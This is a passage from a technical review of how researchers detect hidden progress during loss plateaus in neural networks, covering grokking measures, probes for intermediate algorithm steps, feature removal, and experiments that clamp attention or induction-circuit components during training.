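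This approach doesn't need a finished network, but it still needs detailed knowledge of the task, since the multiplication table contains the answer to every test question. It also doesn't fully solve the problem for modular addition. With a prime modulus, any single frequency can distinguish all the numbers, so addition modulo 113 has 56 equally small candidates, and the calculation doesn't show which a given network will use. One would still have to monitor all 56, much as in the version of excluded loss that Nanda and colleagues proposed for avoiding hindsight.

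### Why the lead times differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring between different pairs of events. In the experiments below, every update uses all the training examples, so steps, updates and epochs are the same unit.

| Measure | Task | Signal | Event it precedes | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted loss | Addition modulo 97 | Halfway down | 95% test accuracy | 1,966 |
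| Excluded loss | Addition modulo 97 | Halfway up | 95% test accuracy | 1,026 |
| Restricted loss | Matching parity | Starts to fall | Test loss starts to fall | About 50 |
| Weight-decay pulses | Matching parity | Effects become ordered | 90% test accuracy | About 4,000 |
| Refit | Addition modulo 31 | 90% test accuracy | Network reaches 90% | Over 3,000 |
| Refit, transformer | Addition modulo 113 | 50% test accuracy | Network reaches 50% | −1,200 |

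The figures of 50 and 4,000 for the parity-matching task exaggerate the advantage of the pulses, because the 4,000 includes the time test accuracy took to rise to 90%. The 1,966 for modular addition also includes most of the rise in test accuracy. Measured from the start of that rise, the midpoint of the restricted loss would come late.

Timing rules don't explain the whole difference, however. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the restricted loss started falling thousands of epochs before the test loss did, compared with 50 epochs before in parity matching. The immediate reason is probably that removing the memorized answers in modular addition revealed a partly formed algorithm, while the checkerboard pattern in parity matching was almost absent until the end, so the restricted loss could reveal little.

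It is still unclear why the pattern formed so late. One reason may be that parity matching has a single pattern, whereas modular addition has several frequencies, which can develop at different times. Lin and Wang suggest that weight decay and the updates from the training loss stayed in balance for most of the plateau, and that the network generalized when weight decay began to outweigh those updates. Their screening for sharp jumps may also have selected the runs with the least gradual progress. A simple test would be to repeat the comparison on unscreened runs.

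## Probes for the intermediate steps of algorithms

The refits in the grokking experiments test whether a network's activations contain enough information to give the final answer. When researchers know the steps of a skill, they can also look for the result of each step, usually with a linear probe. This is a simple classifier or regression trained on a network's activations to predict some quantity, such as whether a column in an addition produces a carry, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's uses and shortcomings, several of which affect what probes can show about a plateau.

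In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) probed transformers learning ten classic algorithms. They call an intermediate result a quiet feature if probes can read it while the loss is still flat or falling slowly, and a loud feature if it becomes readable only when the loss drops quickly.

### Ten algorithms

Two of the tasks were binary addition and multiplication, and a third was to compute the majority vote among the majority votes of four groups of bits. Two more used sequences of numbers. One was to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum (maximum subarray), and the other was to choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. The other five were graph problems, including breadth-first search, which visits the points of a network in order of their distance from a starting point.

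Each transformer learned one task and never saw the same training example twice, so these plateaus resemble those in parity learning on fresh data rather than those in grokking.

Naidu and colleagues set computing budgets from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, with a higher limit for multiplication. At each budget they tried many combinations of model size, batch size and learning rate, and kept the network with the lowest loss on unseen examples. This took 18,544 training runs.

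Six tasks had a clear slow phase followed by a fast one as the budget grew. For four of them (addition, majority, activity selection and maximum subarray), the loss was roughly constant and then fell to nearly zero. For multiplication and breadth-first search, it declined gradually before falling more steeply. Problem length also mattered, since maximum subarray had no such transition for short sequences.

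### Why a carry is worth nothing by itself

The networks added binary numbers starting from the lowest bit, as people do on paper. For 7 + 5, the columns are:

| Column | Bit of 7 | Bit of 5 | Carry in | Output bit | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 | 0 | – |

The output is 00110, which is 12 with the lowest bit first. An output bit is 1 when an odd number of the column's three inputs are 1, so each column is a small parity problem.

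Suppose a network has worked out the carry into column 3 but hasn't retrieved the two input bits for that column. In a random problem, those bits are as likely to match as to differ, so the output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss is 0.69 nats. Knowing the carry doesn't lower the loss until the network has both bits. Having both bits without the carry helps a little in column 2, where a carry arrives only a quarter of the time and the loss is 0.56 nats, but by column 4 the loss is back to 0.69.

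Naidu and colleagues explain the plateau similarly, arguing that getting some carries right does not prevent errors while other parts are missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because a network that can combine the carry with the input bits in the early columns gets those output bits right even if it guesses the rest. In 16-bit addition, getting three of the 17 output bits right would lower the average loss by about 18%. For the loss to stay flat, the network must have the carries before it can combine them with the right input bits.

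### What the probes found

At each output bit, Naidu and colleagues probed for the carry into the next column and the first number's bit in that column, both of which the network would need next. They trained a separate probe for every layer and token position, using 10,000 examples the network had not seen in training. For each position, they kept the probe with the lowest training loss across layers and tested it on 1,000 further examples. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

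| Task | Readable before the drop | Readable only with the drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | Next bit of the first number |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry in the last addition step | |
| Breadth-first search | Queue of points to visit, neighbors of each point | |
| Maximum subarray | Whether the previous number is negative | Largest sum ending at the current number |
| Activity selection | | Start time belonging to each finish time |

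The quiet features in the table did not appear at every position. They appeared first at early positions in multiplication, addition and maximum subarray, and first at late positions in breadth-first search. The results for 16-bit addition fit the arithmetic well, since a carry without the next input bits should leave the loss unchanged.

Many quiet features became harder to read again at budgets beyond the drop. The 2025 version of the paper describes them as disappearing, but in the 2026 version Naidu and colleagues note that the probes still did better than the random baseline. They suggest that the larger training runs may have led to different representations, but they did not test this. Someone monitoring training could therefore mistake a change in representation for a loss of progress if they expected a probe's accuracy to keep rising.

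### Budgets and single runs

Most of these results compare separate networks. A network trained on a tenth of the budget differs from a larger run stopped a tenth of the way through, because its learning rate has already decayed to a low value while the larger run's is still high. The two may also have different batch sizes. If carries are readable in a network with a small budget and the loss drops only in one with a larger budget, the difference between the budgets doesn't measure the lead time within a single run. The fading of quiet features was also a difference between networks, so it doesn't show that any one network lost a feature.

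Naidu and colleagues also followed individual runs. For each task, they chose the best run at the smallest budget that reached 100% accuracy. Quiet features appeared before the loss fell in these runs too, generally at early positions first. This is the evidence that bears on hidden progress during training, but it comes from selected successful runs, so it cannot show how much the lead time varies or how often the same features appear in runs that never succeed.

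### Learning the steps in another order

A network need not learn the steps of an algorithm in the order the algorithm calculates them. In the 2025 version of their paper, Naidu and colleagues report that some features seemed to appear at the same time even though one depends on another in the standard algorithm. They no longer list this among their main findings in the 2026 version.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Shattered Compositionality*. They trained transformers to add four decimal numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even though carries move from the units upward. Making the networks write the units digit first did not change this learning order.

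The researchers' explanation is that networks first learn whatever correlations are easiest to find. A large first digit in one input makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely. But in the lower columns, a single input digit doesn't help predict the output digit until the carry out of that column is known. For example, if a column has two digits and no incoming carry, and one digit is 3 while the other is random, the output digit could be anything from 0 to 9. If the column is also known to produce a carry, the other digit must be 7, 8 or 9, and the output must be 0, 1 or 2. Information about the higher digits thus makes the lower ones easier to learn, although addition is calculated from the lowest digit up.

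When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit with a random one in the training data, the networks failed to learn the lower digits even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Removing the thousands digit from the loss while keeping the correct answers had the same effect, so noise from the random digit wasn't the main cause. Without these changes, the networks learned the first step of the textbook method last, so someone monitoring only for that step would have missed their earlier progress.

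### What the probe can calculate by itself

A successful probe shows that an intermediate result can be read from the activations, but the probe may be doing some of the calculation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with a control task that gives each distinct word a random label, so the probe has to learn the labels itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity suggests the probe could have learned almost any labels. In the paper's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

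The choice of control task matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble natural language, since it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, whether the word is a noun or a verb. A control can also be designed to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, so that a probe can't beat the control by recognizing the position. All 50 of the paper's main probes still beat this control.

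Naidu and colleagues' random-weight baseline controls for a different shortcut. In the middle columns of a binary addition, the carry out is 1 three-quarters of the time when the output bit is 0, and a quarter of the time when it is 1. A probe can therefore predict the carry with 75% accuracy from the current output bit alone. That bit is also available in an untrained network, so a probe trained there can use the same shortcut.

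The baseline does not rule out a more serious shortcut in addition. Once the network has the output bit z for a column with input bits x and y, the carry out is 1 exactly when

x + y > z.

In column 2 of the example, x + y is 1 and z is 0, so there is a carry. In column 4, x + y is 0 and z is 1, so there is none. A linear probe can learn this rule perfectly from the three bits, so the network only has to bring x and y to the position of z for the probe to calculate the carry. A network with random weights would score worse because its attention heads don't retrieve the right bits, not because it can't calculate carries.

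The early success of the carry probes is still evidence of progress, since addition requires retrieving the right input bits. But it could reflect better retrieval of those bits rather than a calculated carry. One could check for better retrieval by measuring where the attention heads attend. Comparing the probe with one trained directly on x, y and z would not show whether the model calculates the carry, because the second probe would predict the carry perfectly. Probing for a quantity that a linear probe cannot calculate from the retrieved bits, such as their parity, would be more informative.

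### Reading the answer too early

Comparing a probe's accuracy with the network's own is also harder than it seems. Billa (2026) trained transformers of several sizes on eight tasks at once and probed the final layer for the next token of the correct answer (*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*). Billa found that, at the last checkpoint before the network began to get at least half of its answers right, the probe's accuracy was well above the network's on every task.

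The two accuracies measure different things, however, because the network had to produce a whole answer and the probe only one token. In the smallest network, the probe got 75% of the tokens right in two-digit addition, while the network got 43% of the answers right. Answers have two or three digits. If errors are independent, 75% accuracy per token gives 42% to 56% accuracy on whole answers, so the probe may have been no better than the network.

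The parity task has a similar problem. The network has to spell out "ODD" or "EVEN", and the first letter determines the rest. Guessing the first letter at random and completing the word gets six out of seven letters right on average, or 86%. The probe's accuracy in the smallest network was 87%. Billa warns that some probes also score well on networks with random weights.

The results for copying five tokens are harder to explain this way. The smallest network copied no sequences correctly, although the probe had 81% accuracy on single tokens, which would give about 35% on whole sequences. But the network reached 50% by the next checkpoint, 100 steps later, so this comparison shows hidden information only shortly before the skill appeared. Scoring the network's own output one token at a time would be a fairer test.

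### Removing a feature

A network may compute an intermediate result without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in controlled tests that probes could read information with high accuracy even when the task didn't need it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the activations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property.

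Naidu and colleagues ran a similar test. A probe for a binary feature calculates w·x + b from the activations x, and a result of zero means that it gives both labels equal probability. They replaced x with the nearest point where the result is zero:

x* = x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²)·w.

With w = (2, 0), b = −1 and x = (3, 5), the probe's result is 5 and the new point is (0.5, 5), with the second coordinate unchanged. They did this at every position, using that position's own probe, and compared the damage with the average damage from removing random directions.

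| Task | Feature removed | Accuracy without a random direction | Accuracy without the feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 100% | 58.8% |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | 100% | 49.6% |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 100% | 24.9% |
| Addition, 16 bits | First number's next bit | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 32 bits | First number's next bit | 99.7% | 7.0% |
| Addition, 64 bits | First number's next bit | 100% | 93.6% |
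| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 76.7% | 56.4% |
| Breadth-first search | Queue | 98.2% | 54.6% |

Removing the carry in 16-bit addition raised the loss from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.031. Removing the first number's bit had no effect in 16-bit addition, but in 32-bit addition it raised the loss from 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.79, worse than guessing every bit. A probe can evidently read the same feature in two networks even if only one of them depends on the direction it reads. The 16-bit network might, for instance, use the sum of the two input bits rather than either bit separately.

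The carry results show that the networks use something along the probe's direction, but the procedure didn't remove all information about the carry. A network that had to guess every carry from the previous output bit would get only about 1% of 16-bit sums completely right, compared with the 58.8% in the table. The carry may also be present in other directions, or later layers may recalculate it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) raises the related concern that a probe may also rely on features correlated with the one it is meant to detect, so removing its direction can damage those features too.

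A bigger limitation for studying hidden progress is that these networks had already learned the tasks. Before the removal, the addition networks had 100% accuracy and the multiplication network had 76.8%. The experiments therefore support Naidu and colleagues' claim that trained networks need these features, but they don't show that the networks used them during the plateau. The experiments also removed each feature at all positions at once, including those where it became readable only late, so the damage can't be attributed to the part learned while the loss was flat.

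To find out whether an early carry feature helps end the plateau, researchers would have to interfere with it during training and see whether the loss drops later than it otherwise would. Repeating the removal during the plateau would not be enough, because the outputs are still close to guesses and removing a useful feature might barely change the loss.

### Replacing one carry with another

Changing a feature's value is a more specific test of whether a network uses it than removing the feature, because researchers can predict exactly how the answer should change. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, 2026) did this with small transformers that multiplied four-digit decimal numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The best network got 89% of the answers right when spaces separated the digits, but only 1% without spaces.

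In multiplication, a carry can be much larger than 1. Suppose the products in one column add up to 23 and the incoming carry is 10. The total is 33, so the output digit is 3. With a carry of 5, the total would be 28 and the digit 8. The researchers took a second problem, in which the products also add up to 23 but the carry is 5, and copied its activations at the space before the output digit into the first problem. If the network uses the carry stored there, the output digit should change from 3 to 8.

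For one of the middle columns, the digit changed as predicted in 46% of cases after the third of the network's six blocks, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Random damage would rarely produce the right new digit. But the experiment can't separate the carry from the column sum, because the researchers paired problems by that sum, which matched exactly in 90% to 96% of cases.

In some other columns, the activations before the digit contained the carry, but replacing them changed the answer much less often. For one of these columns, the network first assembled the carry at a neighboring space and later moved it to the expected one. A probe can therefore find a feature at a position before the network relies on that position for its answer.

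These networks learned the outer digits first and the middle digits last. The middle digits depend on the most products and the largest carries. Satariyan and colleagues ran their swaps only on trained networks, so they did not test whether the representation of the carry forms before the network can produce the middle digits.

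## Experiments that fix or change one component during training

When a component changes early in training, the rest of the skill may depend on that change, or the change may be a side effect of training. Researchers can tell which by altering the component, letting the rest of the network train, and checking whether the skill arrives sooner or later. Swapping or removing components in a trained network can't distinguish the two. Barez and colleagues give the example of Olsson and colleagues' "smeared key", which changes attention so that the previous-token step is built in and an induction circuit can form within a single layer. Lin and Wang's weight-decay pulses also altered training, but they acted on the whole network, so their effect can't be traced to a single component.

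### Tests on a single checkpoint

Inserting a finished component into a saved checkpoint without further training can give a misleading result. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a transformer to fill in the missing entries of 7-by-7 matrices. Every row of a matrix was a combination of the same two rows, so the visible entries contained information about the missing ones. The loss dropped suddenly around step 15,000. Before the drop, the network copied the visible entries and put roughly 0 in the gaps. When the researchers filled the gaps with an arbitrary number such as 0.44, the network copied that too.

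Attention contributed almost nothing at this stage. Forcing every head to attend equally to all positions left the mean squared error on missing entries at 0.224, about what a network would get by always answering 0. At the end of training, the same change raised the error from 0.013 to 0.218, so attention had become essential. Gopalani and colleagues also transplanted the final attention weights into the network from step 4,000, but the error stayed at 0.225, presumably because the other parts could not yet use attention's output. A fairer test trains those parts with the transplanted component in place.

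### A plateau in a moving sum

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, ran this kind of test on a simple task. The network reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and writes 16 outputs:

y_1 = x_1, and y_i = (x_{i−1} + x_i) mod 17 for every later position.

If the input starts with 5, 14, 9, the output should start with 5, 2, 6. The network had one attention head followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Each training step used 256 new sequences.

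The attention was linear, meaning it omitted the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Earlier research had suggested that the softmax can cause plateaus by making gradients vanish. The plateau still appeared without the softmax, although it was longer in networks with ordinary attention.

During the plateau, the network already had a partial solution. It got the first output right, which requires only copying, but mostly got the other 15 wrong. Partial solutions also appeared in other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is the final carry. When rearranging a sequence, it first learned to output the right tokens in the wrong order.

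The wrong outputs were also repetitive. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of outputs were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. Over the same period, the network's internal activations at all output positions except the first became nearly parallel to one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1). Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. It was absent at the start of training. Activations entering the attention layer did not become parallel in the same way, so the collapse arose in that layer.

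Repetition takes different forms in different tasks. When the correct outputs were running totals modulo 17, neighboring outputs were never equal, because no input was 0. The network still used only a few different tokens in each answer, and the cosine similarity reached 0.8. In another task, the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times, and the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetitive answers seem easy for transformers to learn, which may be why they appear first.

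#### The attention progress measure

To follow attention during the plateau, Gopalani and Hu measured how much of it fell on the right numbers:

APM = Σ_{(i,j) in Ω} |A_ij| / Σ_{(i,j)} |A_ij|.

A_ij is the attention score that position i gives to position j, and Ω is the set of pairs that the task requires, such as the eighth output with the seventh and eighth inputs. The formula uses absolute values because linear attention can give negative scores. If an output gives its two relevant numbers scores of 0.5 and −0.3, and the absolute scores for all other positions sum to 0.2, the relevant numbers' share is 0.8. If all scores were equal, the measure would be about 0.08 across the output positions.

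The attention measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely changed, but the attention measure increased noticeably while repetition and collapse declined. Unlike repetition and cosine similarity, the attention measure can be computed only if we know which inputs matter. Gopalani and Hu did not test whether repetition or cosine similarity predicts when a particular run will leave its plateau.

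### Changing the attention scores

The first intervention multiplied the attention scores at the correct positions by a constant c, from a chosen step until the end of training, for every output except the first. With c = 10 from the start, the network learned sooner, and the cosine similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6. When the change began at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped immediately and the network also learned sooner. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau and made repetition and collapse last longer.

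These results show that attention affects the length of the plateau. However, the scaling not only strengthens the signal from the right numbers but also multiplies the gradient passing through their scores by c, so it may help attention itself learn faster.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using attention weights that are already trained. Gopalani and Hu fixed the embeddings and attention weights from a finished network and trained the remaining parts from random starting values. The plateau disappeared, even when they fixed only the attention weights that determine which positions the head attends to, and not those that determine what it copies. Fixing both kinds made learning slightly faster and reduced the peak cosine similarity from about 0.45 to 0.15. Fixing the final MLP or the final embeddings instead left a long plateau.

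The task's arithmetic may explain the difference. If attention finds only one of the two numbers, the sum can still be any of 16 values instead of 17, so the loss on that output falls only from 2.83 to 2.77 nats. Once both numbers are available, the MLP can learn the 256 possible pairs a few at a time, and each one lowers the loss. The loss therefore barely falls until attention finds both positions, but it can then fall gradually as the MLP learns to add the numbers. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn in algorithmic tasks generally.

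These experiments don't show that collapse itself prolongs a plateau, because attention changed along with it. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) describes an artificial task in which collapse apparently didn't prolong the plateau. Networks trained by ordinary backpropagation stayed near the loss of a constant guess for about as long as networks trained by a different method, but only the networks trained by the different method fully collapsed.

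#### Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu also looked for collapse in public language models. They had early checkpoints of four Pythia models (14 million to 2.8 billion parameters) generate eight tokens for each of 100 science questions. The average cosine similarity in the last layer was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at step 600.

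These checks show that collapse happens in larger models, but only at the very beginning of training. Gopalani and Hu did not change these models' attention during training, so the checks don't show that slow attention learning causes plateaus in them.

### Attention from partway through the plateau

A finished attention map can remove a plateau even if the partly formed maps present during the plateau are useless. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues tested the partly formed maps directly in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on invented biographies. During the plateau, the network had learned how common each birthplace or employer was, but not which person had which one.

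The researchers saved checkpoints from this run and then trained new networks from scratch. Throughout its training, each new network used the attention patterns of one saved checkpoint instead of its own. Networks that used patterns from later in the plateau learned faster, and those that used patterns from after the plateau had no plateau of their own. The original network had therefore been making useful progress while its loss was flat.

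However, patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, the network paid little attention to people's names, probably because it was learning which kinds of answer follow which kinds of sentence. Early changes in a component can thus hinder the skill that appears later, and only the retraining experiment shows whether they help.

Baherwani and colleagues repeated Gopalani and Hu's intervention on two other tasks, this time adding a bonus to the right attention scores before the softmax. In a harder version of their parity task, each output bit depended on eight of the 16 input bits. The network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it.

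The other task used rows of colored cells, where a rule determines each cell's color from a window of three cells in the previous row. The rule varied between sequences, so the network also had to infer it from earlier rows. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. Changing the number of possible rules mostly had no effect on the plateau, which also suggests that the network was learning which positions to attend to during that time. In both tasks the right positions are fixed in advance, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that attention patterns that depend on the content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

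### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied a content-dependent skill of this kind in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They used clamping, which holds part of a network's computation at its correct values throughout training while the rest learns.

They motivate the method with a toy model in which three vectors, a, b and c, have to match a target together:

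L = ½ Σ_{i,j,k} (a*_i b*_j c*_k − a_i b_j c_k)²,

where the stars mark the target values. If every vector starts near zero, the loss has a plateau followed by a sudden drop. Clamping c to its target makes learning faster but still abrupt. Clamping both b and c leaves a smooth exponential decline with no plateau.

A version with single numbers instead of vectors shows why. With all targets equal to 1, a changes at the rate

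da/dt = (1 − abc)·bc.

The factor bc slows the growth of a until b and c have grown, much as the product of weights does in the parity networks. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 1 − a, which is largest at the start. The table gives the time the loss takes to halve when the unclamped numbers start at 0.1. These times were calculated from the equations and do not appear in the paper.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Time for the loss to halve |
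| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | a, b and c | 8.7 |
| c | a and b | 1.9 |
| b and c | a | 0.35 |

#### The same test in a transformer

Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a matching task. The network receives two images, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again, and it has to give that image's label. The labels change randomly between sequences, so the network can't memorize them. On the plateau, the network had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, so its accuracy was about 50%. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

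Singh and colleagues kept one head active in the second layer and supplied different parts of the induction circuit from the start of training. In this task, the second layer has to match the current image to the earlier one and copy that image's label to the output.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
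| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar |
| Whole first-layer step | Matching and label copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| Label copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| First-layer step and matching | Label copying | Smooth |
| First-layer step and label copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

The second row gives a reason for caution about progress measures. Researchers commonly track the formation of induction heads by measuring attention to the previous token, but supplying that attention perfectly made little difference to the loss curve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the first-layer step, matching and label copying interact to produce the abrupt drop. Earlier accounts had often treated copying as easy. The clamps show that the model learns matching and copying more or less smoothly when the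 other parts are supplied in each case, but no run left only the first-layer step to learn, so the evidence for that part is less direct.

The parts also respond differently to the data. Using more kinds of image slowed only matching, and using more labels slowed only copying. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network, so researchers could identify which part caused each delay by clamping, but not by watching the drop alone.

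#### Why curves from an ordinary run can mislead

Singh and colleagues compared clamping with progress measures that replace the other components at each saved checkpoint. In the toy model, one such measure is the loss computed with the current a from an ordinary run and with b and c set to their targets. This measure still changes abruptly, because a could not grow in the ordinary run until b and c did. Clamping b and c throughout training shows that a can be learned smoothly.

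The transformer gave a similar result. The measures computed on checkpoints correctly showed that it learned copying before the rest of the circuit, but both parts seemed to appear suddenly. Singh and colleagues therefore describe progress measures as correlational, even when computing them involves changing a checkpoint. The measures show how a component developed in one run, but not how it would have developed if the other components had already formed.

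Removing heads from the finished network was misleading for a different reason. Removing the strongest second-layer head from the network with all eight heads lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads compensated, but that head alone could reach 98%. When the researchers trained networks with only one active second-layer head, each head could learn the task, but later than the full network did, so the extra heads sped up learning even though the final solution didn't need them.

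### Limits of clamping

Researchers can clamp a component to its correct values only if they already know those values. Gopalani and Hu took the values from a finished run or from the rule of the task, and Singh and colleagues wrote the correct attention patterns by hand. The method is therefore useful for explaining a plateau but unsuitable for warning of a skill that researchers don't already know about.

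A shorter plateau also doesn't identify a unique cause. In the toy model, supplying any one of the three vectors speeds up learning, so researchers who tested only one could mistake it for the bottleneck. Comparisons with other components help, so it matters that the final MLP did not remove the plateau in the moving-sum task.

The results can also mislead when fixing a component doesn't help, because a component from one network may not fit another. When Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer at its final weights, the second layer learned much faster if those weights came from a network with the same random starting point. If the starting point was different, the first layer still did its job but stored the results in a form that suited a different second layer, so they clamped activations instead of weights. Gopalani and Hu's fixed MLP may have had a similar problem, since a new attention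 layer would have to learn to supply inputs in the form the old MLP was trained on.

Clamping also changes the training that researchers use it to study, and a clamped network can learn a task differently from an ordinary one. To supply the first-layer step, Singh and colleagues had to separate two signals that an ordinary network mixes, which made the remaining task easier. In another test, they forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label. The network still learned the task, but it did so by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one, a solution that did not appear in ordinary training on five labels.

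Freezing a component can also create a plateau. In deep versions of the networks trained with simplified Muon, Kumar froze the later layers partway through a run, which flattened a falling loss. Unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. The learned features kept becoming better aligned with the target in both cases, so freezing the layers changed whether the loss reflected that progress.

Components that appear to compete may also depend on each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) kept each image's label the same throughout training. Their network first learned to read the answer from the examples in its context, and later relied mostly on labels it remembered. The two strategies shared second-layer heads, and the first could not emerge quickly unless the second was slowly developing alongside it.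 Suppressing the second strategy would therefore delay the first.

Some interventions require less knowledge of the finished network. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, froze single layers at different times while a small transformer learned a puzzle in stages. Each layer had a period when freezing it delayed the later stages, which indicates when that layer's learning mattered without requiring the experimenter to specify what it should learn. *Patterning* (2026) intervened on the data instead. Giving more weight to training tokens associated with the induction pattern made induction heads form sooner, while suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. This method leaves the network free to find its own solution but requires knowing which tokens are relevant to the skill.

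## Component and composite skills in language model checkpoints

Most of the experiments so far trained small networks on artificial tasks. For language models trained on ordinary text, researchers usually rely on the checkpoints that developers publish. They can test each checkpoint on many skills and examine its activations, but they can't choose when developers save the weights. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such checkpoints to find the order in which ten models learned dozens of simple and composite skills. Baherwani and colleagues looked more closely at a few skills just before and after each one appeared.

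### The order in which skills appear

Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", capitalizing a letter or translating a word. They built 38 composite tasks by chaining simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating a Spanish word into English and reversing it, so "hola" becomes "olleh". An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

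The models came from four families (Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360) and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers took about 20 checkpoints from each, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training. They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a threshold. The threshold is either absolute, meaning the same for every model, or relative, meaning a fraction of the model's best score on the task.

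The table shows how well pairs of models agreed on the order of the tasks. The first row covers ten models and the others cover nine.

| Threshold | Mean rank correlation | Lowest for any pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% accuracy | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

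Every model reached the absolute thresholds for copying and simple pronoun questions early. Changing between upper and lower case came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally the harder tasks. This order was similar even in models trained on different data.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement under relative thresholds to poor final scores. If a model's best score on a task is 10%, it reaches half of its best at 5%, when it still can't do the task.

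Tasks that the models never learn are probably another reason. Liu and colleagues rank all of these tasks as tied for last. If two models fail at the same 20 of 100 tasks and learn the other 80 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still about 0.48 on average. A relative threshold mostly removes this tie, because a model always reaches half of its own best score unless that score is zero. Part of the 0.81 may therefore come from the models failing at the same tasks rather than learning the others in a similar order.

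A composite skill usually appeared no earlier than either of its components. This expected order held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases, called weak inversions, the composite appeared before one component, and in three, called strong inversions, it appeared before both.

Some of this order arises because the accuracies of the steps multiply, as in exact-match scoring. If a composite needs two independent and equally accurate steps, each step must reach about 89% accuracy before the composite reaches 80%. The composite would therefore tend to come later even if the model already knew how to combine the steps. Ties also count as the expected order, and they are likely when checkpoints are far apart.

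All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. The component test uses whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", but the composites use single words, so a model might pass a composite test without passing the component test. A model can also give the first letter of the Spanish word for "hello" without translating, because the English word starts with the same letter. Liu and colleagues stress that their dependencies describe how they built the tasks, not how a model computes the answers.

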